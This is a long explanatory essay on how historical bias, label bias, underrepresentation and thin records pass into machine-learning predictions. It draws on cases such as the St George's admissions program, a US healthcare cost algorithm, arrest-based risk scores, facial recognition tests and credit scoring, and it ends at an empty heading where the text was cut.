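# How historical disparities and flaws in training data enter AI models, and what model complexity does to them

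## What it means for a model to inherit a disparity

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose rules are learned from examples rather than written by a programmer. Banks fit such models to records of past loans, and employers fit them to records of past job applicants; both then use the models to score new people. If one group fared worse than another in the records, it will usually fare worse in the model's predictions too. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in outcomes, predictions or errors, and a model inherits one when a difference in its training data reappears in its predictions. A disparity may come from prejudice, poverty, poor record-keeping or a real difference in what people need, and the measurement alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

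### Learning from a table of past cases

The usual method, supervised learning, starts from a table in which each row is a past case, such as a job applicant. Most columns hold features, the information the model uses to make its prediction, such as exam results and years of experience. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome to be predicted, which here is hired or rejected. The model is a formula that turns features into a prediction, and its adjustable numbers are its parameters. A second formula, the loss, measures how far the predictions are from the labels. Training adjusts the parameters until the loss over the whole table is as low as the procedure can get it.

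The chapter *Classification* in Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (2023) describes the ideal score, the one with the lowest possible loss, as a "statistical lookup table". For each combination of features, the table holds the frequency of positive outcomes among people with that combination. Training moves a model towards this table, but real models only approximate it because no dataset covers every combination.

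Suppose two equally qualified groups, P and Q, each send 1,000 applicants to a company, but past managers hired 60% of P and 40% of Q. Someone then trains a model on these decisions to estimate an applicant's probability of being hired, with group membership among the features. Because the groups are equally qualified, we can treat group membership as the only feature.

| Group | Applicants | Hired | Rejected | Score the model learns |
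|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.6 |
| Q | 1,000 | 400 | 600 | 0.4 |

The scores follow from the loss. A hire is labelled 1 and a rejection 0, and the loss for each applicant is the squared difference between score and label. If every member of P gets the score s, the loss for the group is 600(1 − s)² + 400s², which is lowest at s = 0.6. The same sum for Q is lowest at 0.4. Together these two scores give a total loss of 480. Giving everybody 0.5, as equal qualifications would suggest, raises the total to 500. Loss is the only standard that training applies, so the even-handed model counts as worse, and training moves the scores away from it towards the managers' 20-point gap.

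Nothing in the arithmetic refers to fairness or hiring. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, illustrates the general point with two patterns: smoking is associated with cancer, and girls like pink while boys like blue. People want a model to learn the link with cancer and may well want it to ignore the stereotype, but that preference rests on social norms and moral judgment, which are not in the data. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, add that models reproduce unfair patterns only to the extent that those patterns are predictive. If the managers' preference for P had not affected the hiring rates, the model could not have learned it.

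### What a good test score shows

Developers test a model on rows it did not train on, because it could have memorised the training rows. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe the standard routine, in which developers fit the model to training data, choose between versions on validation data, and keep a test set untouched until the end. This is a sound check on whether the model's patterns hold for cases outside its training data, but the test rows come from the same records, and in the example the same managers supplied their labels. If developers hold back 100 applicants from each group, the hiring rates will again be about 60% for P and 40% for Q, so the model that scores P at 0.6 and Q at 0.4 will on average beat the even-handed one again.

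Accuracy measures agreement with the label. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) describes it as the correctness of current decisions "in relation to past ones" and concludes that biased labels also bias the accuracy figure.

Decades ago, an applicant-screening program at St George's Hospital Medical School in London inherited a disparity from the school's staff. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 *British Medical Journal* editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, describes the case. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, studied how his colleagues chose which applicants to interview and wrote the program by hand, adjusting it until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening. It lowered the scores of women and of people from racial minorities, whatever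 their academic record, inferring race from surname and place of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality found the school guilty of discrimination; as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias. It used no learning algorithm, so the case is not evidence about machine learning as such, but it did very well on the criterion that supervised learning uses, which is agreement with the decisions it is meant to reproduce.

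A test can hide a model's errors even when nobody involved is prejudiced. *False Confidence* (2026) examines software that outlines the bones of the neck in medical images. One model's outlines for 76 images scored 0.897 against experts' outlines, on a scale where 1 means perfect overlap. The same outlines scored 0.973 against labels produced by another model. Both models had trained partly on the same expert labels, so they shared some errors, and a test that uses one model's output as the answer key counts those shared errors as correct.

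The solution to biased test labels is to use labels from another source, but these are scarce. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, used one such dataset, which records people's guesses about how each of 856 school pupils would do and how each pupil actually did. They trained models on the guesses and tested them against the real results, which they concede are probably somewhat biased too. The choice of test labels matters because people often complain that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. Removing bias from the predictions must lower accuracy as measured against biased labels, but it need not do so when the labels are better.

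In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) deliberately added errors to seven datasets. They switched favourable labels to unfavourable ones for members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, but left the test data unchanged. This let them measure damage that a test set with the same switched labels would have hidden. However, their test sets are "unbiased" only in that they lack the added errors. One of the seven datasets records whether defendants reoffended, and records of that kind have their own problems.

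### Unfair worlds and faulty records

People use "biased data" to mean two different things. Historical bias is past unfairness that the data record accurately. A data flaw is an error, gap or distortion in how the data record the world. Mitchell and colleagues make nearly the same distinction, but call them societal bias and statistical bias.

Their example of a flaw comes from lending. Some measures of past repayment cover only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities, at least historically, borrowed more from informal lenders, so a person who always repaid an informal lender has a thinner record than one who always repaid a bank. Better records would fix that. For historical bias, Suresh and Guttag point to image searches for "CEO". In 2018 women led 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so a set of pictures with 5% women would have been accurate. Better measurement can't settle whether a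 search engine should show that set.

The hiring records of P and Q show historical bias or label bias, depending on what the label is supposed to mean. If it means whom the managers hired, the records are accurate, since the managers did hire 60% of P and 40% of Q, and the disparity is historical bias. If it means who could do the job, the same records are wrong, and the error runs against Q. This is label bias, meaning that a label departs from the outcome of interest by different amounts for different groups. A developer who says the model predicts hiring therefore has good data about an unfair company, while one who uses the same spreadsheet and says the model predicts suitability has bad data.

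In real cases, unlike invented ones, nobody tells us whether two groups are equally qualified. *Introduction* describes a company whose job performance ratings are lower for one group than for another, and lists possible causes: managers who underrate the group, a workplace that holds its members back, unequal schooling years earlier, intrinsic differences, or some mixture. We can't tell from the ratings alone which of these causes produced the gap.

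Yet the remedy depends on the cause. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague has a model that rates few women as suitable job candidates, and he copies her by collecting more women's applications, along with the ratings that human assessors gave them. His model does not change. The detector had lacked data about women, but the hiring model already had plenty, and its labels were prejudiced. Likewise, adding ten thousand applicants from group Q, hired at 40%, would leave the learned score at 0.4 and only make the estimate more precise.

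### Reproduction, amplification and complexity

The model that learns 0.6 and 0.4 reproduces the disparity in its data. If its predictions for the two groups differed by more than 20 points, it would show bias amplification, meaning that the gap in its predictions would be wider than the gap in the labels. *Introduction* treats reproduction as the default for models trained in the ordinary way, and the arithmetic above shows why. The St George's program was discriminatory but, by the editorial's account, about as discriminatory as the panel it copied. An objectionable output therefore doesn't prove that a model has amplified a disparity, though people often assume it does.

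A common explanation for amplification is that the model is too complex. Complexity can mean the number of parameters, the flexibility of the formula or the number of features, and these need not rise together. The body mass index, which *Classification* discusses as a crude score for diabetes risk, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. It has two features and a fixed formula with no parameters to learn. A table could instead store the observed rate of diabetes for each combination of height and weight, rounded to the nearest centimetre and kilogram. It would use the same two features but could follow any pattern, and with 60 heights and 80 weights it would have 4,800 parameters. A weighted sum of 300 medical measurements has 300 features and roughly as many parameters, but its formula is rigid because each measurement can only raise or lower the score at a constant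 rate.

It isn't obvious in advance which of these is worse for any particular group. The body mass index tends to overstate risk for taller people because of the way it scales with height, an error that the more flexible table would correct. But the table has cells that contain hardly anybody, and adding features quickly makes that worse, since twenty yes-or-no features allow more than a million combinations. Mitchell and colleagues note that changing a model's form can change the disparities between groups, and that changing which features it uses can reverse the order in which it ranks two people. Testing the claim that "complex models" widen disparities therefore requires specifying the kind of complexity.

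### Three ways to compare groups

A claim that a model has inherited a disparity also has to specify which measure differs between groups. The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The error rate by group is the share of a group's cases that the model gets wrong, which analysts often split into people wrongly turned down and people wrongly accepted. The overall error rate is a poor substitute, because a model that gets 5% of all cases wrong may get most of a small minority's cases wrong. A score is calibrated if it matches the average outcome of the people who receive it, so about 60% of the people scored 0.6 turn out to have the positive outcome.

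These measures can conflict. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 ProPublica reported that, among defendants with no later arrest, black defendants were twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that among defendants rated higher risk, about the same proportion of each race were later rearrested. Both statements were true. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that a score can be calibrated within each group and also give people with the same outcome the same average score across groups only if the groups have equal rates of the outcome or the prediction is perfect. Benger and Ligett (2026) note in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that requiring equal selection rates creates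 further conflicts of this sort, except in trivial cases. However, *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that yes-or-no decisions based on calibrated scores can have equal error rates across groups, and demonstrates this with the COMPAS data.

The hiring model is a small example of the conflict. Its scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, since managers hired 60% of the people scored 0.6 and 40% of those scored 0.4. But among the applicants the managers rejected, the average score is 0.6 in P and 0.4 in Q.

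Ordinary training also tends to produce calibration without any special effort. *Classification* reports that a standard model trained on US census data to predict income was close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups and for both sexes. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) gives a theoretical explanation. Under reasonable conditions, the closer a score is to the best possible predictor, the closer it is to calibration by group, and the more strongly it violates equal error rates and equal selection rates.

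Good calibration is therefore weak evidence of fairness, because the check uses the recorded label. Suppose that half the applicants in each group would have done the job well. By that measure, a score of 0.6 is too high for P and 0.4 is too low for Q, although both are exactly calibrated to the managers' judgments. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites an American healthcare algorithm that looked well calibrated across racial groups when the outcome was the cost of care, but showed large racial disparities when researchers checked it against patients' health needs.

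## When the recorded outcome is a poor stand-in for the real one

The outcome people care about is often missing from the data. Hospital databases don't record how much care each patient needs, and police databases don't list everyone who committed a crime. Developers therefore train models on a recorded substitute, such as the cost of a patient's care or a new arrest. Label bias arises when the substitute's errors differ between groups.

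If Y is the outcome of interest and Y′ is the label, then Y′ = Y + B, where B is the error in the record. As with the hiring records, training moves each person's score towards the average Y′ for people with the same features, which is their average Y plus their average B. If B is −3 for everyone, every score is 3 too low and the ranking stays the same. If B is 0 for one group and −3 for another, and the features identify each person's group, members of the second group rank below equally needy members of the first.

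### A healthcare algorithm that predicted cost

The best-documented case is the American healthcare algorithm that was well calibrated for cost but not for health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, who studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), had unusual access to its inputs, scores and label, and to what later happened to the patients. Health systems use it to find people for programmes that offer extra help with complex illnesses, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

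The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider enrolling them.

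At the 97th percentile, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at a given score, black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. That figure measures the size of the problem but doesn't forecast what a better model would achieve, because the swaps rely on how ill patients turned out to be, which can't be known in advance.

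Comparing selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the records and 17.7% of the automatic selections, so the algorithm selected them at a higher rate than white patients. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients, and the higher selection rate did not make up for the difference.

A calibration check against the label, cost, would also have missed the problem, because black and white patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But black patients cost on average $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When a black patient and a white patient have the same expected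 cost, the black patient will therefore tend to be sicker, however accurately the model predicts cost.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of coverage can't explain the $1,801 gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, time off work and childcare, and that race affects how patients and doctors deal with each other. They cite a trial that randomly assigned black patients to black or white doctors. Those with black doctors were more likely to take up recommended preventive care. In the study's own data, black patients had lower costs than white patients for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

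### What changing the label achieved

Cost was a reasonable choice of label because the programmes exist partly to save money and insurers record cost in every claim. The Society of Actuaries had also used cost prediction as its accuracy measure when it evaluated ten widely used algorithms. To test the alternatives, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, leaving race out of all three and changing only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

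| Label | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but none did badly on the others. The racial make-up of the selected group varied far more than accuracy did, and the black share nearly doubled from the first row to the last. A developer who compared the three models only on accuracy would have had little reason to suspect that the choice of label affected who was selected so much.

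Review by doctors made much less difference. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and chance could easily account for the gap.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company to test a label that combined health with cost, without changing the features or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The company planned to include improvements of this kind in a future version.

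Later work has mostly supported the diagnosis, though some of it revisits the same case. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) measured how hard each group's data are for a model to learn. High-risk black and white patients differed clearly on this measure when cost defined who was high-risk, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when chronic conditions defined it. However, Milliman (2020), which sells risk models, applied the 2019 study's definition of bias to two of its own diagnosis-based models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, and found no indication of bias. A vendor's test of its own product deserves some caution, but findings about one algorithm don't automatically apply to every other.

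Developers can also keep the cost label and adjust what the model does with it. A 2025 policy brief from Stanford HAI, a research institute, describes two such adjustments to the formula that sets payments to private Medicare plans. In data on more than 4.3 million people, both met targets for fairer spending without losing predictive performance. This approach suits a payment formula, where somebody has to decide how much to spend on each group anyway, but it is less obviously suited to identifying the sickest individuals.

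### Rearrest as a record of reoffending

Researchers could fix the healthcare label because the hospital also had records of illness. Criminal justice has no equivalent record of offending. Developers of tools such as COMPAS want to predict reoffending but can observe only whether police arrest the defendant again. An arrest depends on what the person did and on whether the police found out and chose to act.

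Speeding is unusual in that citations can be checked directly against behaviour, because a phone can record how fast somebody drives whether or not a police officer is watching. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) used location data from 222,838 drivers for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely to receive a speeding citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. A model trained on citations would therefore overestimate how much minority drivers speed compared with white drivers.

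It is harder to judge whether arrests are a poor stand-in for violent crime. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) summarises the case for treating violent arrests as nearly unbiased. The racial mix of attackers described by victims roughly matches that of people arrested. Earlier studies of incidents known to the police found that black offenders were, if anything, less likely than white ones to be arrested. Officers also have less discretion over a violent crime than over a traffic or drug offence.

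They then tested this on about 3.5 million violent incidents from 16 states between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Police made an arrest in 56% of the incidents with a white offender and 42% of those with a black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and small for rape (27% against 25%). Much of the overall gap came from differences between places. Police made arrests in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were black. Within each city the rates for black and white offenders were similar, but the statewide figures showed a wide gap because so many of Tennessee's black offenders were in Memphis.

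Speeding citations overstate offending by minority drivers, while arrests for robbery and assault understate offending by black people relative to white people, at least for crimes reported to the police. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with black victims, or that communities with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that predicts "any rearrest" combines offences for which arrest records err by different amounts and in different directions. It will also badly underestimate reoffending by sex offenders, since police make an arrest in only about a quarter of reported rapes.

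Researchers still disagree about how much this distorts actual risk scores. In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that rearrest data magnify racial disparities, so correcting a model for fairness can bring its predictions closer to actual offending. They point out that there are reliable figures on whom police arrest but not on who commits crimes. Their opponents reply that black defendants get higher scores partly because they have more prior arrests, which predict reoffending, and that equalising error rates would reduce public safety somewhat. This reply uses arrests both as evidence of past conduct and as the measure of later conduct, so it can't show that arrests accurately reflect either. But the argument that rearrest data magnify disparities is weaker for violent crime than for traffic offences, because victims' accounts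 of violent crime provide a partial check on the arrest data and roughly agree with them.

In *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024) reviewed this literature and found that most tests of risk tools treat arrest as if it were an unbiased measure of crime. They also found little research that tried to measure how much bias arrest records introduce. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) propose one way to measure this bias, by estimating the offences that the records leave out and then rechecking the scores. Past decisions about where to patrol also affect which crimes enter the data.

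### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

A developer who has to use a biased label can still choose the features. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that including every available feature can be a mistake when the label is biased. Developers are usually advised to include them all, on the theory that training will use the features that help and ignore the rest. Complexity here means the number of features.

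If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably offended less, assuming the neighbourhood itself has no effect on offending. This is because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. The same person will probably offend less in future, yet is more likely to be arrested again. A model that uses neighbourhood as an input will correctly predict a higher chance of arrest, and anyone who reads its score as a risk of crime will wrongly conclude that this person is more likely to offend.

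A simplified model, whose equations Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set out in a 2023 preprint of the paper, makes it possible to put numbers on this. Offending in one year has a correlation of 0.4 with offending in the next. Arrests depend on offending and on the level of policing, each with a weight of 0.4, plus chance. Every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everybody gives a mean squared error of exactly 1. If neighbourhood has no effect on offending, the best linear predictions of future arrests have these errors:

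| Features used | Error in predicting arrests | Error in predicting offending |
|---|---|---|
| None (the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

The third model is the best of the three at predicting arrests but the worst at predicting crime, where it does worse than having no model. When the neighbourhood is left out, the score is 0.22 times the number of past arrests (on the standardised scale). Adding the neighbourhood lowers the weight on past arrests to 0.08 and gives the level of policing a weight of 0.37, although policing has nothing to do with how much anyone offends.

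The general result covers any true outcome Y, label Y′, set of existing features X and candidate feature Z. It compares the ideal predictions of Y′ with and without Z:

extra error on Y from adding Z = (reduction in error on Y′) − 2 × (average covariance between the larger model's score and Y, among people with the same X)

In the example, the reduction in error on arrests is 0.115 and the covariance is −0.024, which gives an extra error of about 0.162 on offending. Surprisingly, the formula adds any improvement on the label to the error on the true outcome. Adding the feature therefore helps only if the covariance with the true outcome is large enough to outweigh that improvement. If the covariance is zero or negative, leaving the feature out is always better. A simpler test is available when the larger model is linear in Z. Leaving Z out is better if, among people who are alike on the other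 features, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the true outcome in the other, or not correlated with the true outcome at all. When the label's errors are random noise unrelated to the features, none of this applies, and extra information helps, as is usually assumed.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on two datasets, the first containing 25,918 felony arrests in one American county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also knew whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Both models learned from real rearrests, but the researchers had to simulate the offending. The model without location did better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with location did better when they assumed these people were sufficiently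 more likely to reoffend. Which model does better therefore depends on the assumption, and these results are not evidence about which assumption is true.

The second test is more informative because it uses the healthcare data, which include both cost and illness. (The public version is synthetic, to protect patients' privacy, and imitates the patterns in the original.) One model predicted cost from 150 features, and the other from the 128 left after the researchers removed past costs and demographic details. At every programme size they examined, the model with fewer features identified more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases and selected more black patients.

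The rule is hard to apply in practice because it depends on how a feature relates to the true outcome, which nobody recorded. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people, or checking whether the decision holds under a range of plausible assumptions. They advise particular caution about features with no direct bearing on the risk.

### Features from an expert rubric

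Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, turn that advice into a procedure. They use only a list of things that experts consider relevant, rather than starting with all the available information and removing what looks suspicious.

Their test used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each one from 4 to 20, and the researchers treated these scores as the truth. They then created biased labels by adding an average of b points to men's scores and subtracting an average of b points from women's, with b ranging from 0 to 2.5. Models are normally given an essay or a reference letter as an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. Here, the embeddings had about 1,000 numbers per applicant. The researchers left out gender, but given the embeddings of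 a randomly chosen man and woman, a model could still correctly identify which was which 99.6% of the time.

To measure bias, Isley and colleagues rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar cues, and took the average difference between the two scores. For an ideal predictor, they proved that

bias = bias with accurate labels + 2b × D

where D is the average difference between the two versions in the probability, judging from the features, that the applicant is a man. The 2b is the gap that the researchers added to the labels. The formula shows that this gap reaches the predictions only to the extent that the features reveal gender. With the embeddings, D was 0.91, so nearly all of it got through. The bias with accurate labels was −0.64, slightly in women's favour. When b is 1, the formula gives men an advantage of about 1.2 points for otherwise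 identical applications, and when b is 2.5 it gives them 3.9, on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. By that point there were almost no women among the top fifth of applicants.

As an alternative, the researchers worked with the admissions staff to write 396 rubric items covering areas such as coursework, grades, work experience and the content of recommendation letters. A language model scored every application on each item, and the researchers trained a simple statistical model on those scores. The rubric features revealed little about gender (61.7% on the same test, where guessing would give 50%), and the model's predictions showed almost no bias at any value of b. Of the methods compared, the rubric also produced the most gender-balanced admitted classes and the highest true scores.

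The comparison also supports the argument about extra features. Models that used the embeddings, alone or with the rubric, predicted the biased labels more accurately than the rubric alone did. But when the researchers compared the predictions with the officers' original scores, the rubric alone was the most accurate.

These results depend on several assumptions. The formula requires the error in the label to depend on group membership and on nothing else in the application. The method needs a rubric that includes everything that legitimately matters, which takes time and expertise to write. The test also favoured the rubric, because the staff who helped write it worked for the programme whose scores were treated as the truth. On two outside measures, earlier grades and scores on a standard graduate admissions test, the rubric was competitive but not always the best.

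A rubric also can't protect against prejudice about the items on it. If past officers undervalued public service because women did more of it, the model will learn to undervalue it too. Isley and colleagues simulated a similar problem by adding points for applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. The rubric included field of study, so the model could learn this bonus. The model still gave the male and female versions of an application the same score, but the quality of the admitted class fell as the bonus grew.

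## People missing from the record, and decisions that shape what is recorded

A model can learn badly from a dataset even if every label is accurate, because of what the dataset leaves out. It may include too few people from a group, or too little information about each of them. Sometimes an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. A bank, for example, can't observe whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid a loan. Collecting more records of the same kind helps only when the problem is too few people.

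### Too few people from a group

Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days patients take to recover from an operation. Members of group P take 10 days on average and members of group Q take 20. The model has no data on group membership and only one parameter, s, the number of days it predicts for everyone. With 900 patients from P and 100 from Q, minimizing the total squared error means minimizing 900(s − 10)² + 100(s − 20)², which gives s = 11. This prediction is one day too long for the average member of P and nine days too short for the average member of Q. Counting each Q patient nine times would raise the prediction to 15 and make both errors five days. A model with a separate number for each group would get both averages right.

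This can happen without underrepresentation. A group is underrepresented when its share of the data is smaller than its share of the population the model will serve. If a tenth of the hospital's patients belong to Q, the data represent Q in exact proportion, and the prediction is still off by nine days. Underrepresentation makes the error worse because it pulls the prediction even closer to P.

Small groups also give unreliable estimates. If recovery times within each group have a standard deviation of 6 days, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.2 days for P and 0.6 days for Q, and only more patients from Q can reduce Q's error. More patients won't reduce the 6-day spread between individuals, so to predict who recovers quickly, the hospital needs more information about each patient.

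Face analysis software is the usual example of a system that works badly for people missing from its data. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two standard collections of face images at the time, about 80% and 86% of the people had lighter skin, so underrepresentation was an obvious possible cause. However, Buolamwini and Gebru didn't have the companies' training data, so their test could measure the errors but couldn't establish what caused them.

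Those results describe products from 2018, but large gaps have since turned up in a different kind of system, which matches a face against a database. British police run about 25,000 searches a month comparing images from sources such as CCTV with custody photographs in the Police National Database. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the results of a National Physical Laboratory test, published in December 2025. The rate of false matches was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. Among black people it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women, so a comparison by race alone would have hidden the much higher rate for black women.

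According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, these figures apply to the system at a lower setting, and the Home Office has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully pressed for a system with known biases because a more accurate version gave them fewer suspects to pursue. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, learned of the problem only a week before it commented publicly, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

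The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tests programs that check whether two photographs show the same person. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leading programs have changed but the differences between demographic groups remain. In *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (2026), Singal reports that the ranking of programs that estimate a person's age depends partly on demographics. A buyer therefore can't assume that the program with the best overall result is best for its own customers.

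Underrepresentation does not explain all such gaps, and Ceccon and colleagues found in 2025 that it matters less than researchers often suppose.

### Too little information about each person

Credit bureaus hold files on millions of Americans from every group, but some files contain very little. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the credit reports of 50 million consumers to study how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, predicted whether mortgage applicants would fall seriously behind on their debts within two years. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen person who keeps up with payments has a better score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

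The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter of applicants than for the rest. Ethnicity was inferred from names and addresses, and a credit bureau estimated incomes. A lower AUC means the score is worse at separating a group's good risks from its bad ones. This differs from a score that is consistently too harsh on a group, which would leave the ranking within the group unchanged.

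Blattner and Nelson distinguish two possible sources of the problem. Modelling bias arises when a model turns data into predictions, as when the hospital used one number for two groups that needed different ones, or let the larger group dominate the loss. Data bias is in the records, such as the spread in recovery times that the hospital had no information to explain. Developers can remove modelling bias by training the model differently, but this does not remove data bias.

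To find out which was responsible, Blattner and Nelson built their own models from the records of 364,979 mortgage applicants. They used a simple logistic formula with 35 features and two more flexible methods, random forests and XGBoost, with 219 features. All were less accurate for minority and low-income applicants. The gap barely changed when they trained a separate model for each group or reweighted the data so that both groups counted equally.

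The simple 35-feature formula did not have a wider gap than the flexible models, and it did not gain more from separate training. This is evidence against the explanation that separate models added nothing because the flexible models had already inferred group membership. Simple formulas are worse at that inference, so the 35-feature formula should have differed on both counts. Greater complexity, in both the flexibility of the formula and the number of features, neither caused the gap nor removed it.

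Differences in the credit files themselves explained much more of the gap in AUC, with the length of credit histories, past defaults and types of loan together accounting for 46% to 53% of it. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority consumers were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. They were also about twice as likely to have a severe past default, which makes later behaviour harder to predict.

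The rest of the gap was mostly among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that some lenders, such as payday lenders, don't report missed payments to the main credit bureaus, but adding payday loan data did not narrow the gap. Blattner and Nelson also suggest, from only indirect evidence, that minority and low-income applicants have less stable incomes, which would make a first default harder to foresee.

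A better algorithm can't supply the missing information. If two people have identical credit files, each listing one credit card, any model that uses only those files must give them the same score, even if one will repay and the other won't. At most, a more flexible model may estimate more accurately how often people with such files repay.

### How a noisy score leads to rejections

A noisy score costs people loans even when it is right on average. A careful lender who knows that a score is unreliable will give it less weight and rely more on the average for the applicant's group. Blattner and Nelson's model of a mortgage lender works this way. If creditworthiness has a variance of 1 within the group, and the lender has no other information, the estimate is

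estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × group average, where w = 1 / (1 + variance of the noise)

Suppose two groups are equally creditworthy, with an average of 0, and the lender approves anyone whose estimate is above 0.5. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in the first group, so w is 0.50, and 2.2 in the second, so w is 0.17. (Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise for minority applicants was 2.2 times as large as for others; the other numbers here are invented.) An applicant with a score of 2 gets an estimate of 1.0 in the first group and 0.34 in the second, so only the applicant in the first group gets a loan. In each group, 31% of people are truly above the cut-off, but the lender approves 24% of the first group and 11% of the second.

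In the actual market, other factors also affect approvals, including real differences in default risk and information beyond the credit score. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. When Blattner and Nelson simulated a market in which the scores were equally precise for both groups, the approval rate for minority applicants rose by 8 percentage points, which closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from people lenders would have wanted to approve if they had known their true risk.

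For low-income applicants, however, approvals rose by only 0.8 points. Better information also revealed some applicants to be bad risks, so some people who would have got a loan no longer did. The claim that equal precision would halve disparities in approval holds for minority applicants but not for low-income ones. Both figures come from a simplified market with perfect competition between lenders and are not forecasts.

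### When rejection hides the outcome

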